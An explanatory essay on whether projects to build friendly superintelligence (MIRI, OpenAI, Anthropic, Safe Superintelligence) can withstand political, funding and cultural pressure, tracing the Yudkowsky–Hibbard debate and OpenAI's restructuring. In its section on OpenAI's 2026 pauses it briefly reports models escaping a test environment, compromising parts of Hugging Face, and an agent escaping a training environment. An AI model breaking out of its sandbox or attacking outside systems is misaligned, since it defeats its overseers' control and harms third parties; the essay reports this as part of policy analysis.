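# Can a deliberate project to build a friendly superintelligence survive politically and socially?

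## What is a project to build friendly superintelligence, and what would count as its survival?

A friendly-superintelligence project is an organised effort whose stated purpose is to build an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people and good for humanity. The Singularity Institute, a small American charity, began the first in 2000. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence followed, and several writers have proposed that governments take over the work. Making such a machine friendly is a technical problem, but the people who try also need money, staff, chips and the tolerance of governments and the public, possibly for decades. A project may close if it loses any of these, or it may give up its purpose to keep them.

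### The terms

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, requiring only that an AI can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI, which reaches the human level only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. An AGI would reach that level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. The paper treats the distinction as sharp for simplicity but allows that it may be less clear in reality.

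The Singularity is the period of very fast change that some expect once machines more intelligent than people drive further progress. An AI that designs AI better than its makers do could produce a better successor, which could do the same again. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) adds that such a system could acquire more hardware, and that transistors run faster than neurons. For these reasons, Yudkowsky thought AIs might quickly go far past the human level.

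Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed from the start to benefit humanity and to keep doing so as it improves. The term describes how the AI behaves and leaves the mechanism open, though Yudkowsky rules some mechanisms out. He says designers may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because these safeguards might work for a while but would then fail completely. He also considers it prudent to assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force. Its good behaviour must therefore come from its own goals, and must be in place before it becomes more capable than its makers. This makes the technical problem an institutional one too, because a group that means to get friendliness right first must be willing to hold back a more capable system while it does so, even when others press ahead.

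There is less agreement about what counts as friendly behaviour. As Yudkowsky put it, "Ask twenty different futurists, get twenty different answers." Yudkowsky hoped to reduce the disagreement by making the right action depend on facts, and imagined a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so evidence could settle the dispute. But Yudkowsky also admitted to knowing of no interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in these terms. A project's founding purpose can therefore be read in more than one way from the start, which makes it harder to judge later whether the project has kept to it.

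### Where AI stands in December 2026

These ideas were speculative in 2001, but companies now plan for them. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model began the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra can also find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*. Nobody has announced a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks that superintelligent AI researchers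 might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on such limits for superintelligence.

### Projects, firms and labels

A project to build friendly superintelligence exists to bring about a good outcome and sells AI as a means to that end, so there is at least in principle a point at which it ought to stop selling, or stop building. Most firms that sell AI also say they want it to do good, but a firm that only sells AI makes its systems safe because customers, courts or insurers require it, and nothing in its purpose would oblige it to continue if safety became unprofitable. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity,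 and Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. The purest statement of such an aim comes from Safe Superintelligence, whose founders announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

A company can say it is building friendly superintelligence without being committed to it, though. Microsoft has a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that is meant to pursue "humanist superintelligence" in the service of people, and Meta has renamed its AI research arm to stress superintelligence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. The team's purpose, as Suleyman describes it, fits the definition of a friendly-superintelligence project about as well as Anthropic's mission does. But Microsoft would be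 much the same company without the team. Whether the team is such a project or only has the label depends on what Microsoft does when the team's purpose conflicts with the company's interest.

Governments might also run a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US national project, in which the American government brings AGI or superintelligence development into one programme. Barnett and Scher base the scenario on accounts by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and consider it unacceptably dangerous. The project's immediate aim is American control over AI development worldwide, so it counts as a friendly-superintelligence project only if one accepts that such control would serve everybody. In other proposals, several states would build the technology together, often on the model of CERN, the European physics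 laboratory that its member states fund jointly.

The table compares these projects. One term in it, "public benefit corporation", means a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

| Project | Founding aim | Source of money | Who controls it | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (2000), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Create a Friendly AI | Donations | Its own non-profit board | Turned to policy work from 2023; Barnett and Scher, of its staff, argue for a global halt |
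| DeepMind (2010) | Build general intelligence and use it to solve other problems | Private investors, then Google | Google, its owner since 2014 | Google's main AI laboratory, now Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI (2015) | AI that benefits all of humanity | Donors at first, then investors and customers | Since 2025, a non-profit foundation that appoints the board of a public benefit corporation | Sells the GPT-6.2 models; twice paused some training in 2026 |
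| Anthropic (2021) | Develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Investors and customers; public shareholders since November 2026 | The board of a public benefit corporation; by design, a trust comes to choose most of it | Sells Claude Fable 5.2; on the stock market |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | A safe superintelligence and no other product | Investors, among them Nvidia and Alphabet | Privately held, under co-founder Ilya Sutskever | No product as of late August 2026 |
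| US national project | Reach advanced AI first and control its development | US government | US government | Proposal |
| International project | Build it jointly, so that no single state owns it | Member governments | A joint body | Proposal |

Among the five that exist, only the oldest still lives on donations, and it no longer tries to build anything.

### Three tests of survival

"Survival" could mean several things here, and an organisation's friends and critics often talk past each other because they have different ones in mind. A friendly-superintelligence project survives in the full sense if it passes three tests:

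1. The organisation still exists.
2. Its founding purpose still governs it.
3. It can still act on that purpose at a cost to itself.

A project can survive in one sense and not in another. OpenAI is thriving, but its Superalignment team, which Sutskever led and which worked on controlling superintelligence, is gone. MIRI still exists and has kept its concern for humanity's safety, but it has no frontier model to hold back. Anthropic still exists and still has its mission in its founding documents, but in February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control.

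It is easy to check whether a project still exists, but harder to judge whether it has kept its purpose, because an organisation rarely announces that it has dropped it. The usual failure is mission drift, in which the aims of those the organisation depends on gradually replace its founding purpose. The places to look for drift are the power to appoint and dismiss leaders, and the wording of the mission. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares with which it elects directors, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's members as financially disinterested. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In a later announcement of a new trustee,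 Anthropic gives the mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". The two wordings are compatible, but a company could serve the second without building anything, whereas the first commits it to developing AI.

MIRI is a harder case. It has abandoned its founding purpose if that was to build a Friendly AI, but it has kept the purpose and changed the means if the aim was for the arrival of machines smarter than people to go well. Barnett and Scher write that humanity should not build AI that could cause extinction until there is justified confidence in a good outcome. The second reading seems fairer, though even then MIRI has survived as an organisation and a cause, not as a builder. Safe Superintelligence may soon raise a similar question. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), an investor said in August 2026 that the company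 would launch its first language model within days. Because the company promised a single product, its founders would then have to explain how selling a different one serves the original goal.

The third test is necessary because an organisation can pass the first two without ever having to choose between safety and profit. When the safe course is also the profitable one, a devoted project and an ordinary firm behave alike, so the evidence has to come from cases where safety and profit conflict.

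OpenAI supplied one in the summer of 2026. In July its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. As it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning (reward-based training) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also added monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent escaped a training environment. Constantin quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying this pause came "at a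 real competitive cost".

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI can make a small sacrifice for its purpose, but weak evidence about a large one. OpenAI did give something up, and a firm with no purpose beyond sales might have given up less. But the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, the estimates of the loss are the company's own, and the company also had self-interested reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that without a pause even more of its researchers would have left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Keeping valuable staff would offset part of the loss from a pause. Freedman still considered the effort legitimate, and expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company.

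Anthropic's record can be read in two ways. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic revised its safety rules and withdrew its promise to pause. In August, when OpenAI was about to announce its own pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. If the safeguards work, declining to pause is not a failure, since the test is whether a project can make sacrifices for its purpose when it has to. Giving up the commitment in advance counts more against Anthropic, because it removed a rule that would have bound the company when stopping was expensive.

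Safe Superintelligence has gone two years without a product and, according to a report in Globes, turned down an offer from Meta to buy it. Its chief executive at the time, Daniel Gross, left for Meta anyway (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). But the company has raised more than $7 billion, so it has not yet had to choose between its purpose and staying solvent.

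### Three kinds of pressure

The pressures that push a project towards failing these tests are political, institutional and cultural.

Political pressure comes from people with state power, who can forbid, require or delay what a project does. Axios reported that in August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had to take account of a federal review of new models. The review was officially voluntary, and the government had not published its details. A project in that position no longer decides alone when to release a model, and cannot easily tell its staff or investors what the rules are.

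Institutional pressure comes from the bodies that supply a project with money, chips and contracts. The founders of Safe Superintelligence promised in 2024 that their business model would insulate the work from "short-term commercial pressures". Hetzner (2024), writing in Fortune at the launch, noted that it was unclear how they would cover their expenses and earn investors a return. By August 2026, Globes reported, based on unattributed estimates, some of those investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Such pressure is ordinary for a company with large backers and no revenue. Nvidia's position is more unusual because it is both a leading investor in the company and the supplier of chips for its next stage of growth. The project could therefore lose both money and compute if it quarrelled with Nvidia.

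Cultural pressure comes from what people in and around a project regard as normal, admirable or reckless. It works mainly through staff, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can leave. In July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, 1,134 employees of these and other developers joined a call for caution. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits builds on this and other earlier calls. In a laboratory where most researchers thought caution naive, cultural pressure would discourage it.

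## Can such a project stay out of politics? The first attempt and its critics

The Singularity Institute hoped to escape most of these pressures by staying small, living on donations and not involving governments. It followed this plan for more than twenty years, but now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. An early critic, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued from 2003 that the institute's hope was mistaken. He was right about a lot, though some of his own proposals were no safer than what he criticised.

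### Why the institute wanted no regulation

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that the best protection already existed, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem of friendliness. He expected Congress or a committee to enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to it, probably unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought would fail. In his view, a review board could help only if some leading project was even less competent than the board, and the board would impose its ideas on all the other projects too.

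Yudkowsky also doubted that a court could tell whether a project had complied. Suppose a law required programmers to write modular code, meaning code built from self-contained parts. The law could make a programmer who did not understand the idea write code that looked modular, but probably not code that was modular. He thought a law requiring friendliness would have the same problem, and preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory.

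Yudkowsky was even more dismissive of a ban. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that "we" give up the most dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He argued that if America and most other countries banned AI, chips would keep improving until a state that ignored the ban could build it, then a faction, and finally a lone hacker. The institute preferred "selective support", which meant building the technology it wanted to arrive first and persuading other projects to adopt its methods. Selective support could do some good from the first donation, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power.

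Yudkowsky saw that all this depends on clever researchers beating rich ones. More computing power reduces the skill needed to build an AI, but not the skill needed to make it friendly. If funding came to matter more than intelligence, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of friendliness. With enough computing power, a project that skipped friendliness would finish first, and humanity might survive with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. The field has since moved much closer to the case that worried him, because only very rich organisations can now afford the compute to train a leading model.

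### Hibbard's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. He argued that people with wealth and power will realise that the Singularity could end or entrench their position, and will try to steer it. The breakthroughs may come from individual researchers, many of whom want AI to serve everyone. But rich organisations will get their ideas, because the researchers will publish them, sell them or develop them for hire, or a government will seize them. The most powerful AIs will run on computers costing billions of dollars, and whoever owns the computers will choose the AIs' values. Hibbard expected companies to choose profit, and governments to choose political and military power. He concluded that only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's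 interests, through regulation and an agency to enforce it.

Nothing in this argument requires the researchers to be selfish or careless, so a project cannot answer it by pointing to its good intentions.

In *Re*, sent to two mailing lists the next day, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that "there is nothing to fight over." He argued that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger is someone doing it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that anyone with that understanding would use it for something "small and mean". People without it who tried to make an AI serve them would get a machine that did something other than what they thought they had asked for. On the concern that researchers might sell out, he answered that the institute was a non-profit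 and that he was "not for sale at any price."

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. They included the ideas that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that everyone's AI will improve at roughly the same rate, and that officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. He allowed that if AI turned out to be something officials could understand and voters could usefully dispute, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

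Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the same list, thought the real disagreement was about whether one AI would improve itself into a superintelligence before anyone could react (a "hard takeoff") or machines would approach that level gradually (a "soft takeoff"). Hibbard agreed in *RE* (2003) that speed mattered, since regulation would come too late in a hard takeoff. But he expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the Singularity to come years or decades after them, which would give frightened voters and politicians plenty of time to intervene.

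I do not need a soft takeoff to find Yudkowsky's answer incomplete.

Yudkowsky argued that a fight over the AI would be pointless, but a project is in danger if powerful people merely believe there is something to win. He himself expected that anyone who thought AIs simply follow orders would want to be the one giving them.

### A rule specific enough to enforce

Later that month Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said none had managed it so far. Hibbard sent a draft three days later, in *Re* (2003). It would require any learning machine that could perform more than a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10^15 (a million billion), to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the only thing that its learning rewards. Experts on human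 behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. People who needed more computing power for harmless uses could apply for an exemption.

Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only the government could build such machines, in a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and it would pursue several competing designs. Powerful chips would detect when someone had linked them into a large cluster and stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The milder version would also license private projects, with inspectors inside their design teams and the burden of proof on the designers. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation and that professionals would have to refine his proposals.

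The happiness requirement supports Yudkowsky's fear that lawmakers would choose a plausible rule that does not work. He warned in 2004 that an AI rewarded for making people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that a superintelligent mind would hardly be worse than people at telling humans from drawings. But Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, pointed out to him in their *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) that being able to tell the difference does not make a machine care about it.

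The enforcement plan looks much better in hindsight. An inspector can count chips and measure computing power without understanding what an AI values, so most of Yudkowsky's objection about courts doesn't apply. Two decades later, the institute itself proposed limits of this kind.

### A design meant to leave nothing worth fighting for

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gave a fuller version of the claim that nobody need fight over a Friendly AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.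 It would act where those wishes agreed, and shut down safely if they were too chaotic to predict. CEV was only a starting point, because humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace the procedure with something else.

To show why rivals might accept this design, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. They fear ruining the future of Islam through a mistake they cannot see, so they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing the AI instead. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so they need advice that he would also want them to follow, such as not trusting one's present opinions and including everybody in the extrapolation. If each side would give the other that advice, they have much less reason to fight over who writes the code.

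Yudkowsky claimed less for the argument than his critics sometimes suggest. It applies only to projects cautious enough to fear their own errors, and when he asked whether two such projects would still have something to fight over, he answered, "I honestly don't know." He also conceded that the programmers choose the starting definition of volition and that different definitions might lead to different final results, which does leave projects something to fight over. A government would also have to take the programmers' word that they had built CEV and not an AI that favoured themselves. Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete before he had finished it, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later presented CEV as a goal only for people extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

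### Would the state take over? The Davida case

Hibbard thought CEV repeated the original mistake. If the institute told people to ignore politics, it must be planning to build AI before anyone else, and he could not see it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If people's extrapolated wishes failed to agree, its machine might not create a superintelligence, but nothing would stop somebody else from doing so. And if the institute did build AI first, he thought the American government would "simply take over their project" and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published. Hibbard said exactly this had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee.

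Wallerstein (1982) gives the details in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. In October 1977 the university applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device that Davida had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. If he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' that October.

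The case supports only part of Hibbard's prediction. The government silenced Davida, but it did not take over his work, and the standard order stated that it did not mean the government had adopted the invention. The government also lifted the order after about two months. Bremer (1978), the patent counsel of the Wisconsin foundation, wrote in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* that the foundation had not used the formal procedure for getting the order lifted, and that other action by the university's administration had apparently succeeded. Davida had the support of a university and newspapers, which a small charity that kept away from politics might have lacked.

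A government can also get much of what it wants without prosecuting anyone. Wallerstein reports that after the dispute, a group of academics and the National Security Agency's general counsel recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency for review. Only Davida dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. By 1982 researchers had submitted about 46 papers. The agency objected to two and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but it still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Superintelligence would be a far larger breakthrough than any paper on codes, so the mild outcome of 1978 offers only limited reassurance about how a government would respond to it. Wallerstein also warned against applying the lesson to other fields, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers.

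Hibbard thought openness offered some protection. In 2003 he wrote that it was hard to imagine a safe Singularity created in secret, and that an intelligent machine would probably not stay hidden for long in a rich, open society with plenty of whistleblowers. He also thought the public had a right to be involved, because anyone who wanted humanity to be safe out of respect for it should also ask for its consent.

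### Why should anyone trust this team?

The government never had to decide whether to seize the institute's AI, because the institute didn't have one. Its more immediate problem was persuading donors that it was the right group to build one.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, explained why he would not recommend the institute. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause, but he found the institute's arguments weak and its endorsements unimpressive. He could find no public statement from two well-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, endorsing its specific views. The institute seemed to believe that its people were unusually rational, yet it had few achievements to prove it and had passed up chances to test itself. It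 worked mostly on things other than AI or the theory of friendliness. In 2009 it had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered.

This matters for politics because Yudkowsky's case against regulation depended on the ability of the best researchers. Karnofsky, a sympathetic outsider who had read most of the institute's publications, could not find evidence that its researchers were the best. A legislator would have had even less reason to leave the matter to them.

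Karnofsky's other main objection would apply even to a more capable team. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the institute's AI was friendly, he put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90 per cent. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a few people would be placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without testing it first. He thought donors would help the institute's mission more by withholding money than by giving it. If the fear was that someone would launch an unsafe AI to get ahead of rivals, he favoured security measures to stop them, since people in that much of a hurry would ignore a theory that slowed them down. Hibbard had reached much the same conclusion from the opposite starting point.

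Hibbard was still pressing his case that year. He told Muehlhauser that he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that learned the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and served only them. Muehlhauser took that risk seriously, but doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated. Hibbard thought it was impossible to slow AI down, even though he wanted regulation. Muehlhauser thought it was very difficult, but suggested persuading a few key researchers to change course, or having governments treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he saw that the second approach might start an arms race.

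### From building to halting

The institute, now called MIRI, changed course several times. MIRI (2024) says that its founders, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It says the institute turned to what it now calls the alignment problem in about 2003, although *Creating Friendly AI* shows that Yudkowsky was working on it by 2001. From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built up communities concerned with rationality and existential risk. It moved to mathematical research in 2013 and to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. By the end of 2020 its leaders judged that this programme had "largely failed".

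In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and they had found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings about extinction than they expected. Such efforts seemed to them "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to work than any other plan they knew of. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

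*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. The treaty is close to the ban that Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2001 as "implausible to the point of impossibility". It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, and MIRI's governance team has published its reasoning for where to set the computing thresholds. Hibbard's draft limited how fast a machine could compute rather than the size of a training run, but both proposals rely on computing power being easier to police than intentions. The treaty also fits the present better than Yudkowsky's old picture of a lone hacker does, since training a leading model now takes a great many chips.

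MIRI now works much like a campaign group. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its staff gave interviews and appeared on Fox News, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was due to debate whether to ban superintelligence at an event at Yale. The governance team published six papers. In October MIRI updated a memo that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures supporting international cooperation on AI.

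No investor or customer pushed MIRI into this change, so calling it simple mission drift would be unfair. But MIRI had no large business to lose, so its example is weak evidence of whether a richer project could do the same.

### How Hibbard's predictions have fared

Hibbard was most clearly right about ownership. Large companies and their investors pay for the leading models, and two of the rivals he named in 2005, Google and Microsoft, are now pursuing very advanced AI. He was also right that the work would happen in facilities too large to hide. His timing was good too, since OpenAI announced the start of the "AGI era" 23 years after he wrote that intelligent machines were decades away. So far, progress has looked more like his soft takeoff than Yudkowsky's hard one, with several developers improving their models over years. Hibbard also expected years or decades between the first intelligent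 machines and the Singularity, and that part of his forecast is still open.

Hibbard was wrong about what would take the most time. He believed that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses unless it connected the word with how horses look, sound, smell and feel. Language models, trained mainly on text, now reason well about many things without that sensory experience.

His prediction that owners would set the AIs' values has proved only partly right. The companies do decide how their models behave, and they need revenue. But he expected researchers to have little say once they worked for rich organisations, and he underestimated how much scarce staff can demand. OpenAI's pauses and the employees' call for caution in 2026 suggest that staff have some influence, but don't show how much they would have if safety became very expensive.

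Hibbard thought that once machines surprised people with their intelligence, politicians would no more allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. That has not happened so far, at least in the United States, where federal review of new models was still officially voluntary in August 2026. He also found it easy to imagine a vast government project for safe AI, which remains a proposal. He did better in 2005 when he predicted that if the institute ever entered politics to stop others from building AI, it would probably lose, because voters would value what the technology gave them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They do not say whether voters' enjoyment of AI is the reason, and the campaign is only a few years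 old, so Hibbard's prediction could still prove wrong.

No government has yet taken over a leading AI project, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that one may try to override a developer's rules. Hibbard's prediction about a small group reaching advanced AI before anyone else remains untested, because no such group has done so. He also warned in 2003 that researchers would sell their breakthroughs to wealthy organisations, and DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google four years after they started it.

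## Can the mission survive the money it needs?

The Singularity Institute could keep its distance from companies and governments partly because it cost little to run. Its 2009 budget was less than $600,000. OpenAI spent about that much every ten minutes in 2025, when its costs came to $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The $34 billion figure comes from an audited statement that Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the money went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

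Donors do not give on that scale, so a project that wants to train leading models needs investors, cloud companies, customers or a government to pay. All of them expect something in return and can stop paying. This gives the project a reason to please them that is unrelated to its mission, and that reason gets stronger as the project spends more. This can happen without anyone changing their beliefs. A laboratory that needs customers hires people to serve them, and after a few years those people may outnumber the ones who came for the mission.

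### What each funder can withdraw

A donor can refuse to give again but usually cannot get an old gift back. Donors tend to ask for evidence that the work is going well, as Karnofsky did of the institute, and a donor who pays for much of the work may ask to run it. OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, testified that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, demanded control and stopped funding OpenAI when the others refused, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

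Investors can decline to put in more money, which matters most to a company that spends more than it earns. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, about $21 billion less than its costs. Investors ask for growth, and eventually for a way to sell their shares.

Cloud companies and chip makers can withdraw compute. They ask for long purchase contracts, and they often help the buyer pay by investing in it. In April 2026 Amazon promised Anthropic another $25 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. According to the investment firm InterCapital, only $5 billion of Amazon's money came upfront, and up to $20 billion depends on Anthropic reaching milestones. Anthropic also rents computing clusters from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. SpaceX has merged with xAI, the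 AI developer that Musk founded in 2023, so a competitor could take away part of Anthropic's compute within three months.

A supplier that can switch off the machines has this kind of leverage even without votes. Anthropic has a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

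Customers can leave fastest. They want models that are capable, cheap and easy to use, so they may switch if a safeguard gets in their way. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slow growth partly to several models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Governments can cancel contracts or withhold permissions, and they tend to ask for whatever serves national security.

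One company can hold several of these powers at once. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and supplies its compute. Alphabet has invested in Safe Superintelligence while building its own AI models, as Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

### How OpenAI moved from gifts to shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit to guide the development of AI for the good of humanity. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that its founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. Musk paid for much of the early work, giving $38 million according to Daily Journal and AP, or approximately $44 million between 2015 and 2017 according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Either sum would have covered less than half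 a day of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

By 2017 the founders were arguing about how to raise much more money. OpenAI's lawyers later said that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reports. They also said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit arm that year, on condition that he control it. Musk told the jury that he left because his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share. Even in his account, part of the quarrel was over his share of a company, which suggests that he had not ruled out a for-profit.

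Brockman's private journal shows that at least one founder saw a moral problem. In November 2017 he wrote that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to being a non-profit if it was going to become a benefit corporation a few months later. In another entry he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

Musk left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, more than twenty times everything Musk had given. It agreed to invest $10 billion more in 2023, and Musk claims that this deal removed the caps. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, leaving the non-profit with about 26 per cent of the shares, though it still appoints the board. By May 2026 the company's valuation was $852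 billion.

Each of these steps was a fairly modest change from the one before, and nobody had to choose the whole change at once. A donor in 2015 shown the 2025 arrangement would probably have thought it was a different organisation.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by taking money given for a charitable purpose and using it for something else. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

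Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. He also wanted a payment to OpenAI's charitable arm. The Next Web puts the amount at up to $134 billion, while *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) puts it at $150 billion.

OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk's gifts came without conditions. It said Musk knew this and was suing to damage a competitor after failing to get control.

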